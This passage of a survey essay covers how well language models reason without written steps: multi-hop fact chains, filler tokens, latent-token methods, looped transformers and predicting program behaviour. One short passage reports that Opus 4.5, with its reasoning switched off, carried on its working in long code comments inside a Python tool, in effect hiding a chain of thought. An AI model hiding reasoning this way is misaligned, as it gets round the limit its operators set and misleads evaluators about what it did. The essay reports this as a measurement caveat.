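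If layer order were the only obstacle and facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order by luck, and models could answer those directly. Balesni and colleagues tested this with 693 chains of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", to rule out memory and shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on the individual facts, and for 450 of the chains they also trained them on the combined question. On the other 243, the models could recall each fact and generally did well when they wrote the middle name first, but their direct answers were no better than chance, far below 50%.

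The researchers then made Llama store the facts in the right order by training only its early layers on the marriages and only later layers on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed at chance. Adding a training signal that pushed the activations in layer 10 to represent the middle name didn't help, because the model learned to do this only for the chains it was trained on and not for new ones.

Their best guess is that the model learns to use "Hay" in two different ways. It learns from the marriage to produce activations that make "Hay" the likely next word, and from the birthplace to start from "Hay" as a word in the input. These two representations may be different, in which case the second half of the network can't use what the first half produces. Writing the name solves this because the output becomes an input.

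Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) provides good evidence for something like this. They tested a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once, on two-link questions whose middle link was missing from all the two-link training examples. Every fact is available again on the second run, so layer order can't be the obstacle, but the model still answered almost none of the questions. Zhang and Chen then built looped models, named Baton, that turn the middle link back into the form of an input token before the second run. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly after training on answers alone. When the training covered every token, as it does for ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then fell, even though the model could still recall both facts.

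### Facts that models can combine

Invented facts may be harder to combine than facts a model has seen in ordinary text. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues made up only the first link, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. The second link was real, such as who created Scala. Llama 3 8B gave the invented facts correctly more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered the combined questions correctly without intermediate steps about 20% of the time. That is far from reliable, but no shortcut can explain the correct answers, because the people in the questions are invented.

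Models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts shared a training document, the model may simply have learned to connect the first name with the last, much as Prystawski and colleagues' networks could make accurate guesses about variables that had appeared together.

The ability to follow a chain of links develops late, even when all the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that gave three people's birth years, stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the others was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with eight billion parameters reached only about 50% after training on a trillion tokens, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when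 the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on chains of two, three and four links. The number of layers the models needed grew in proportion to the number of links, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially. Pan and colleagues note that training on short chains first considerably reduced the extra data needed, though Yao and colleagues found that it didn't eliminate it.

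### Longer chains in the newest models

In January 2026, Greenblatt published new tests on real facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. A typical question asks which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. He chose facts that rarely appear together and made sure that naming the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. These are some of the scores for direct answers, in percent:

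| Model | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

On questions with four links, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 and Gemini got their scores with the help of filler tokens. Without them, Gemini got 46% on two links and 18% on three. Since filler tokens add no serial depth, at least some of Gemini's failures without them must have had a cause other than too little serial depth. Greenblatt also warns that Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, and there is a small chance that it sometimes did hidden reasoning.

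Recalling several facts side by side is easier than chaining them. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were right 128 times out of 128 when asked to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which Euler died. They did worse when asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. This sum is simpler, but the model then has to use it to look up another fact. Gemini got this right 80% of the time with filler tokens, and Opus 4.5 never did.

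Recalling the facts was a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the possible facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 followed two and three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time.

Eight months later, GPT-6 Astra could go further from memory. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, many of them newly invented. One question starts from a capital city, goes to the inventor its airport is named after, counts the letters in the inventor's surname and asks for the element with that atomic number. Subramani made it longer by hiding the capital behind more and more links. The scores are percentages of correct answers over 20 or 50 attempts:

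| How the question describes the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Astra was probably following the chain at least some of the time, because its accuracy fell with each added link. Few airports are named after inventors, so a model could guess the inventor and ignore the geography, but if it did only this, it would score about the same on all four versions. Subramani estimates that Astra can follow four or five links when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. He calls the test unsystematic and isn't sure he counted the links correctly in his charts.

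The top score applies only to the shortest version. Subramani estimates that someone who knew the facts could answer even the longest version in under two minutes. Such a person would presumably score much higher than 20%.

Astra reportedly loops its layers, though this is unconfirmed, and the looping might explain some of its advantage. A model with 60 different layers and a model with 30 layers that run twice have the same serial depth of 60 stages. The first can use a fact stored in layer 10 only at stage 10. The second can use it again at stage 40, so a link it finds at stage 25 can still lead to that fact. Looping therefore puts more pairs of facts in a usable order. Subramani suggests this explanation only as a hypothesis, and Zhang and Chen's results show that looping by itself isn't always enough.

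### Steps without words

Some models are designed to feed their activations back in instead of writing out text. Coconut, introduced by Hao and colleagues in 2024, uses the list of numbers from the last layer as the input at the next position, without first turning it into a word. This list can carry much more information than a written token. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tested Coconut and a similar method, CODI, with six of these inputs, called latent tokens, before each answer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so it has only 12 stages in a row to produce a direct answer. With the six latent tokens, it has more than 80.

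Both methods learn from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces the written steps with latent tokens one at a time. CODI uses distillation, and trains a version that writes its steps alongside one that doesn't, matching the activations of the second to those of the first at a key token. These are the scores on arithmetic word problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that take three to six steps, in percent:

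| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 Small | ProsQA, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written steps | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

On the logic puzzles, models seem to do better with latent tokens than even with written steps. Earlier work attributed this to the model searching many routes through the puzzle at once. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent tokens short and found that the models almost always gave the same answer with none. They then used the same data to train models that could answer directly, with latent tokens, or with written steps. On ProsQA, Coconut's direct answers were exactly as accurate as its answers with latent tokens. The advantage came from training that included the correct steps, not from extra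 computation before the answer.

On arithmetic, the original models needed at least some of their latent tokens, and the researchers could often read the intermediate steps in them. One problem asks how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers converted each latent token to its closest word, they found the two products and their sum, 30, 40 and 70, in that order. Depending on the model, they could recover a complete correct solution this way for up to 65–93% of the problems it got right. The model was carrying out the steps without putting them into words, so its success doesn't show that the steps were unnecessary.

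However, in the models that could answer in all three ways, latent tokens beat direct answers on arithmetic by at most 5.9 points and did slightly worse in two of four cases. Written steps beat latent tokens by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

Results on chains of facts are more encouraging. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a method that was nearly as accurate as written steps on two-link questions and took less time to answer. When the facts were in its training data, its accuracy was more than 20% higher than that of other methods without written steps. It also avoids having to pass the learning signal back through a long sequence of latent steps during training. With ten steps, doing so makes training take about ten times as much compute.

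Looped models rerun their layers instead. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, Raschka traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which repeated a single layer and could learn to stop earlier at some positions than at others. In Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, a small additional network sets the number of runs for each token. In its tests, ordinary transformers did better at the smallest size, but the looped ones matched and often outperformed them at larger sizes.

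Looping saves memory because the model stores each layer only once, but it doesn't save computation. Running Nanbeige4.2-3B's layers twice takes about as much computation as running twice as many separate layers once. Its developers also tried running them more than twice, but the gains were small, and training became slower and less stable.

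## Competition mathematics answered at once

Competition mathematics problems vary more than chains of links. Solving one usually takes recalled facts, a choice of method and several calculations, and the problem doesn't show how many steps it needs. In December 2025, Greenblatt tested 21 models on such problems for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, using the prompt from the first section, which contains ten solved examples and an instruction to answer immediately.

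One of his two problem sets contains 3,000 arithmetic expressions generated by a program, each with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99. In this example, the double slash means "divide and round down":

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

A person would probably write something like this:

- 77 − (−56) = 133
- −35 × 23 = −805
- −805 / 30 = −26.83, which rounds down to −27
- −27 × −68 = 1,836
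- −65 − 1,836 = −1,901
- 133 − (−1,901) = 2,034

The first line doesn't depend on anything else, but the other five form a chain.

The other set has 907 mostly easy competition problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and most of the rest from little-known Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to find the area of an isosceles trapezoid whose slanted sides are 30 cm long, whose diagonals are 40 cm and whose longer base is 50 cm. A slanted side, a diagonal and the longer base form a triangle with sides 30, 40 and 50. This is a right triangle, so its height from the longer base is 30 × 40 / 50 = 24 cm. Each slanted side then covers √(30² − 24²) = 18 cm of the longer base, which leaves 50 − 2 × 18 = 14 cm for the shorter base. The area is 24 × (50 + 14) / 2 = 768 square centimetres.

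Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right area without writing any of this, in a run where the prompt stated the problem five times. In the same run it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11. (There are eight, from 121 to 979.)

### Half the problems without steps, nine in ten with them

Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the competition problems when it had to answer at once and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the answer key, since Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 extract the problems from PDFs and thinks more than 2% of the entries could be wrong.

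These are the direct-answer scores of some older and newer models, in percent:

| Model | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.1 | 53.2 |

The newest models of 2025 were far better than GPT-4 at answering competition problems at once, but progress was uneven. GPT-5.1 came out a year and a half after GPT-4o and is much stronger when it can reason, yet its direct answers were hardly any better. A model can evidently improve at working through problems without improving much at guessing the results.

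### Stating the problem twice

Greenblatt also changed what stood between the question and the answer. In some runs he repeated the problem several times, and in others he added filler tokens, usually the numbers from 1 to 100 or 300. Neither gives the model any new information. These are the changes in the direct-answer score, in percentage points:

| Model | Competition, problem stated 5 times | Competition, filler to 300 | Arithmetic, problem stated 10 times | Arithmetic, filler to 100 |
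|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +4.0 | +2.1 | +8.3 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | +4.2 | +1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +6.0 | +5.8 | +13.0 | +11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +7.5 | +6.7 | +17.1 | +13.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +6.6 | +7.2 | +15.1 | −21.4 |

Changes of a point or so may be noise. Opus 4.5 rose to about 51% on the competition problems with either method. On the full arithmetic set, stating the problem a second time raised its score from 46.2% to 55.1%, and with further copies it levelled off at about 60%. The type of filler made little difference. Opus 4.5 got 51% with counting, 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum", a fake-Latin placeholder text. Too much filler can be worse than a moderate amount. On arithmetic, the model did better with 100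 numbers than with 1,000.

Repetition may have an advantage over filler because a model can attend only to earlier text. When it processes the 77 at the start of the expression above, the rest of the expression isn't available yet. In a second copy, every position can use the whole problem. This would explain why GPT-5.2 gained much more from repetition than from filler, though the strongest Claude models gained about equally from both.

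Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, and the study doesn't establish why. The filler may have disrupted the format of its answers. Baherwani and colleagues saw this in another model, Qwen3-235B, which got 90.6% of their multiplication problems right without filler. Filler made of the names of animals, fruits or colours cut this to nearly zero because the model produced long texts instead of short answers. Filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised the score by 1.5 points.

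A reader of Greenblatt's study proposed a different reason for the gains. Language models are sensitive to wording, and his prompt told them that the filler was there to give them "extra space to process the problem". That might simply signal that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt checked this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| No filler, and no mention of it | 45.2% |
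| Filler, with the explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, without the explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

The promise of extra space did almost nothing without the tokens themselves, so for this model the wording can't be the cause.

### What the extra positions do

Separate tests in 2023 found that two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) asked in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* whether transformers are unable in principle to use filler or just hadn't learned to.

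They trained a small four-layer transformer on a matching task. The input is a list of items, each made of several digits, and the network has to decide whether the digits of any three items add up to a multiple of ten in every place. For the items 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because 75, 22 and 13 give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. One method is to add every pair, then look for a third item that brings one of the sums to a multiple of ten in every place. Four items have six pairs and twelve items have 66, but each pair can be added independently. One layer can therefore add all the pairs at once, one at each filler dot, and the next layer can look for the third item.

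The network learned to solve the task perfectly with dots but failed without them, even after five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots only when the training data also contained written solutions that listed the pair sums in this parallel form. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, didn't teach it to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although their architecture didn't rule it out.

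Filler still can't add serial depth, because a dot doesn't return any result to layer 1. In the arithmetic example, the model could compute 133 at one filler position and −805 at another, but −27 has to be computed in a later layer than −805. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler therefore remains within TC<sup>0</sup>, the class of fixed-depth circuits from the section on shuffles, as long as the amount of filler grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

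For some tasks, replacing written steps with dots also requires an extremely long chain of thought. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies the task of deciding whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The chain of thought only has to grow in proportion to the list's length if the steps are written out, but it has to grow faster than any fixed power of that length if they are replaced with dots. The proof covers a simplified kind of transformer whose attention heads each pick out a single position, so it doesn't carry over directly to real models, which can count by averaging over many positions.

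Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used the logit lens to study filler positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. This technique converts activations in the middle of a network into the words or numbers they are closest to. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The first number typically appeared on the early filler positions and the second on later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

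To test whether the answer depends on these positions, they copied only the filler's stored activations from one problem into another. On questions that add a given number to one recalled fact, the model then gave the other problem's answer 13% of the time. More often, the copied activations only made that answer much more likely, raising its rank among the candidates from about 96th to about 11th.

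Another task was a chain of equations. Given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the model has to find 3da − 79, which means computing 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%, even though each step depends on the one before. The model evidently had enough layers for four operations in a row but lacked room to carry them out reliably. On the filler positions, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from layer to layer as in a direct answer, but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison rests on averaged pictures of a single task.

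The gains Greenblatt found fit the same account, but he couldn't tell whether the extra positions help with anything besides arithmetic, because even the problems that people find hard for other reasons involve some arithmetic.

Nobody trained these models to use filler, and it isn't clear how they learned to. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no reinforcement learning for reasoning in steps, so the ability doesn't depend on such training. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested models saved at different points in their training and found that the ability develops during pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. That study also found that smaller models gain more from filler, while in Greenblatt's tests the weak models gained nothing. The two studies used different tasks, and the useful type and amount of filler varied from model to model, so a weak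 model that gains nothing from one kind of filler may still gain from another.

Filler also adds little processing time, because a system can process the whole prompt in parallel, including 300 numbers of filler, whereas 12,000 tokens of reasoning take 12,000 forward passes in sequence. But filler raised Opus 4.5's score by only about six points, compared with 45 for reasoning.

### Remembered answers and hidden working

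Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% on older public problems, apparently from memory. These came from MATH, a widely used benchmark, and from past papers of the AMC and the AIME, two American competitions for high-school students. Anyone who tested only these problems would have concluded that the model hardly needed intermediate steps for competition mathematics.

Greenblatt guesses that most of the problems in his own set were somewhere in the training data too, though usually without the answer next to them. Two findings suggest that memorised answers don't explain the results. Accuracy dropped on harder problems, and at a given difficulty, the model did about as well on the roughly 40 problems from a contest held after its training data ended as on the others. Any memorised answers would raise the direct score more than the score with reasoning, which is already near the maximum, so the true benefit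 of the steps may be slightly larger than 45 points.

Hidden working has the same effect on the direct score, because a model with its reasoning switched off can still write steps if it has somewhere else to write them. Greg Burnham found that Opus 4.5 did barely worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, with its reasoning switched off. The model had a tool for running Python code, and it worked on the problem in long code comments, had the program print something trivial, and then started on the next piece of code. Its score therefore still reflected a chain of thought. Greenblatt's prompt prevented this for Opus 4.5 by giving the model no tools and starting its reply with "Answer:".

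### A large jump in September 2026

Greenblatt's follow-up from 26 December 2025, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, converted models' scores into minutes to compare them over time. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME. Greenblatt then calculated how long a problem would take such a student if a model had a 50% chance of answering it correctly without intermediate steps. This time was 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5, and for the best models it had been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, it would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026.

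GPT-6 Astra, released that month, far exceeded this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested Astra on 897 competition problems, apparently from Greenblatt's set. Astra answered 77% of them correctly at once, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5 earlier. Adding filler numbers raised Astra's score by 2 points with 10 numbers, 6.5 with 50 and about 12 with 500. The score with 500, roughly 89%, is close to what Opus 4.5 had scored nine months earlier with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any run with filler.

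Memorised answers could explain part of the jump, but probably not all of it. A model that had stored the answers shouldn't need 500 extra positions to produce them. Astra also did much better than its predecessor on the newly invented questions in the previous section, which can't have been in its training data.

Greater depth doesn't obviously explain the result either, since OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Fortune reports that OpenAI's researchers also told critics they had limited how much the model loops its layers. OpenAI confirms that Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer, but it hasn't published an explanation of how.

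The improvement was also much smaller on some puzzles. Astra's direct answers were right on 31% of sudoku questions, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. Astra was right on 15% of questions about KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic clues. People often solve these puzzles by entering a number, following its consequences and removing it if it leads to a contradiction.

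## Predicting what a program will do without running it

A competition problem leaves the choice of method open, but a computer program sets out every step, and anyone who follows it correctly gets the right output. Here is a short one in Python, a widely used programming language:

```
x = 7
for i in range(10):
    if x % 2 == 0:
        x = x // 2
    else:
        x = 3 * x + 1
print(x)
```

On each of its ten passes, the loop halves x if x is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 7, x becomes 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20 and 10, and the program prints the 10. The code gives no apparent way to get this result without computing the nine numbers before it.

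If we delete the condition, so that every pass triples x and adds one, the values are 22, 67, 202 and so on. Now there is a formula for the value after n passes:

x = 7.5 × 3<sup>n</sup> − 0.5

For ten passes this gives 442,867. A thousand passes would take only about fifteen multiplications, because repeated squaring builds up large powers quickly.

The original program also has a shortcut, but the obvious way to find it is to work through the first 16 passes. After those, x is 1, and from then on it cycles through 4, 2, 1. Subtracting 16 from a million passes leaves 999,984, which is divisible by three, so the program ends on 1.

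### Processes without a shortcut

In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term computational irreducibility for processes whose result nobody can get with much less work than carrying out the steps. One of his main examples is Rule 30, which fills a grid with black and white cells row by row. A new cell is black if exactly one of two conditions holds: the cell to its upper left is black, or at least one of the cells directly above and to its upper right is black. If the first row has a single black cell, the middle column goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues in a way that looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether finding the nth cell of this column always takes work at least proportional to n.

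No predictor can work out, in half a million steps, what every program will have printed after a million steps. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then prints something different from the prediction. That program would finish well within a million steps, and the prediction would be wrong. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns made this kind of argument precise in 1965.

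The argument rules out a predictor that is fast and right about every program. It allows one that is right about nearly every program people actually write, and it doesn't show that any particular process, such as Rule 30, lacks a shortcut. To show that, someone would have to exclude every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Wolfram's broader claim, that irreducible processes are common in nature and among very simple programs, rests on examples and not on a general proof. (Irreducibility concerns the total amount of work, while the depth limits in the section on shuffles concern how much of it can happen in parallel.)

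### Learning to follow code

Early neural networks had to produce a program's output directly. In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Zaremba and Sutskever trained recurrent networks to read a short program one character at a time and then produce its output. The researchers used only programs that can be evaluated in a single left-to-right pass with a fixed amount of memory. The networks learned the task, but only with a carefully arranged mix of easy and hard training examples. With the same kind of training, a network added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

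In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues (2021) let transformers write on a scratchpad before answering, an early form of chain of thought. For Python programs, the scratchpad listed each line as it ran and the values of the variables. They also tested scratchpads on a simpler calculation, evaluating a polynomial for a given x. On this task, trained models were right 31.8% of the time when they answered directly and 50.7% of the time with a scratchpad.

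Meta's FAIR CodeGen team applied the idea on a much larger scale in *CWM* (2025). They recorded the execution of more than 120 million Python functions and trained a 32-billion-parameter language model, Code World Model, partly on these records. The model can therefore write a trace that gives the next line of code and the values of the variables at every step.

For a test they used CRUXEval, a set of 800 short Python functions, each with an input, for which the model has to give the output. They tried four methods on two versions of the model, one from before its reinforcement learning and the final one. These are the percentages of correct outputs:

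| Method | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Trace that jumps straight to the result | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Full trace | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Free reasoning in words | 83.3 | 94.3 |

The first two methods leave out the steps. They differ in format, and the direct-answer prompt also includes solved examples, which may explain its higher score. Writing out the steps in either form greatly improves the score.

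Adding traces (recorded runs) to the training data also made a big difference, raising the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9% in a trial with smaller models of eight billion parameters.

### Why free reasoning can beat a literal trace

Free reasoning does better than a full trace, which is surprising because a trace follows the program exactly. This was true only after reinforcement learning, which raised free reasoning's score by 11 points and left the trace's almost unchanged. Free reasoning also takes more computation, averaging 1,164 tokens compared with 497 for a trace.

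One weakness of a trace is that the code fixes the size of the steps. A single line may convert some text to capitals, cut it into pieces and sort them, and the model has to do all of this between one entry and the next. A model that reasons freely can split up such a line itself. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) took programs that Code World Model had failed on and rewrote them without changing what they do, for example by spreading a nested expression over several lines. This raised the model's score on CRUXEval from 85.0% to 90.4%.

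It can also leave out steps. This function serves as the worked example in the prompts for traces:

```
def f(a, b):
    y = a
    for i in range(b):
        y += y * i
    return y
```

For f(1, 3), the trace starts with y = 1. The first pass adds 1 × 0, the second adds 1 × 1 and the third adds 2 × 2, so y becomes 1, then 2, then 6. Adding y × i to y is the same as multiplying y by i + 1, so the result is always a × 1 × 2 × … × b. Someone who notices this can work out that f(1, 10) is 3,628,800 without tracing all ten passes.

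In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite recorded traces as ordinary prose, where one sentence can summarise a long loop. Training on this prose raised the CRUXEval score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 48.5% to 75.5%.

Training on traces written in prose also seems to do less damage to a model's other abilities. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (Jung, Zhou and Chen, 2025), a small Qwen3 model's average score on a range of reasoning tests fell from 56.7% to 36.4% after training on raw traces, but rose to 58.5% after training on the same kind of traces in prose instead.

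### Where written traces go wrong

Some traces are too long. Rahmani gave Code World Model up to 8,000 tokens per program, and the traces exceeded that limit for 0.8% of the programs in CRUXEval and 4.1% of those in HumanEval, another set of short programs.

Most of the other errors involved strings, which are pieces of text. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CRUXEval but 73% of the wrong answers. Rahmani blames the way models cut text into tokens. On its own, "-." is a single token, but "a-.-.b" is cut in different places, so that token doesn't appear. A model that has to split the text at every "-." therefore can't find the separator by looking for its token.

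Rahmani then tested functions nested inside one another, so that each works on the previous one's result. With numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, the model got all 70 programs right, even with five functions in a row. With strings it did badly, although it had been right 95.3% of the time on average when it applied just one of the functions. The last column shows what accuracy would be if each function carried that same risk of error, independently of the others:

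| String functions in a row | Correct | Expected from single functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 58% | 87% |
| 4 | 39% | 82% |
| 5 | 25% | 79% |

The errors build up much faster than they would at a fixed error rate. One likely reason is that each function turns the text into a less familiar string, which is harder for the model to process. An estimate of a whole chain's accuracy based on single-step error rates can therefore be far too high.

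To test longer traces, Rahmani used the earlier five-object shuffles, written as lines of code that rearrange the values of five variables. Accuracy fell as the programs grew from 8 to 128 lines and collapsed beyond 64. Most errors began when the model wrote down a line that wasn't the next one in the program. It applied that line correctly, but everything after it was wrong.

When Rahmani supplied the right line at every step and the model only had to update the variables, it was still right 90% of the time after 128 lines, which corresponds to less than one error per thousand updates. Ordinary software could easily supply the lines for a program that runs straight from top to bottom. With loops and conditions, the next line depends on the variables, so the software would have to do much of the work of running the program.

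In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to predict what 427 programs would do on 12 inputs each. The models were right between 85% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, the source of the programs and the type of input. They failed roughly twice as often on extreme inputs, such as empty lists or very large numbers, as on ordinary ones.

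Nearly half of the failures on valid inputs were calculation errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, worked out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 and carried the error through the rest of the program. It also counted 96 items in a list of 100. In another case it did every step correctly and got "aaayyyaba", but then answered "aaayyyaab".

Claude Sonnet 4 failed on a program that computes an MD5 hash, a kind of fingerprint of a piece of text. MD5 mixes the text in 64 operations, each of which depends on the previous result, and a single wrong bit changes the whole fingerprint. On another program, which builds a long list of growing numbers, Claude calculated correctly up to a point and then made up the remaining large values.

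### Whether a program ever stops

For some questions about programs, running the code isn't enough. Take this loop:

```
while n != 0:
    n = n - 2
```

A loop that subtracts 2 from n until n equals 0 stops after five passes if n starts at 10. If n starts at 7, it goes through 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and so on without end. Running the program can show that the first case stops, but not that the second never does, because a program that is still running might stop on the next pass. Reasoning can show this, because subtracting 2 from an odd number always leaves an odd number, so n never reaches 0.

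Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it stops. The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of what the predictor predicts. But many programs stop or run forever for reasons that are easy to understand, and a predictor can do well on those.

The Code World Model team asked their model to predict whether each of 230 small Python programs stops on every input. Half of them do. For the other half, the model also had to name an input that keeps the program running. It scored 37% when it answered directly, 55% with a brief chain of thought and 94% with full reasoning. Answering "it stops" every time would score 50%. The team had expected the task to be hard, and they warn that results on small, self-contained programs are weak evidence about real software.

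Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, used a harder test consisting of the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of an international competition for verification tools, which try to prove properties of programs automatically. A correct "stops" earns 2 points, but a wrong one loses 32, so the researchers drew ten answers per program and treated any disagreement as "don't know". With this method, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the 2025 competition.

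If a program doesn't stop, the competition also calls for a proof in the form of a path through the code that repeats forever. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program runs forever, it gave a valid proof only 41.4% of the time. A correct verdict without a proof is hard to use, since nobody can confirm it by running the program. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

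Writing the proof in the competition's format was part of the difficulty. Sultan and colleagues also tried asking for just the exact condition under which each of 40 short programs runs forever, such as "x is negative and y is zero". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for proofs in the competition's format. It was right 77% of the time on 40 programs whose conditions involve products or squares.

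### Why not just run the code?

A computer runs a typical CRUXEval function in a tiny fraction of a second without making mistakes, while even the best method in the table took over a thousand tokens and was wrong about one time in 17. Predicting the output makes little sense if the code is complete and safe to run. A tool can also correct errors in a model's reasoning. When Abdollahi and colleagues gave the models a tool for calculations, it corrected 58% of the calculation errors from their study.

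Maimon and colleagues list reasons to predict a program's output instead of running it. The code may be unfinished, it may need other software that is hard to install, or it may be risky to run without a protected environment. They had models write several solutions to a programming problem, predict what each would print on the sample tests, and submit the one predicted to pass the most tests. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points. Actually running the tests worked slightly better.

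Running code is also less useful if the code may be wrong. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, studied a task in which the model gets only a problem description and an input, and must give the correct output. It can write and run a program, or outline the method in pseudocode (a mixture of code and plain language) and work through that in its reasoning. When GPT-4 Turbo's programs were correct, running them gave the right output every time, while working through pseudocode gave it 86.7% of the time. When the programs contained errors, running them gave the right output only 39.4% of the time, because the computer executes the errors too.

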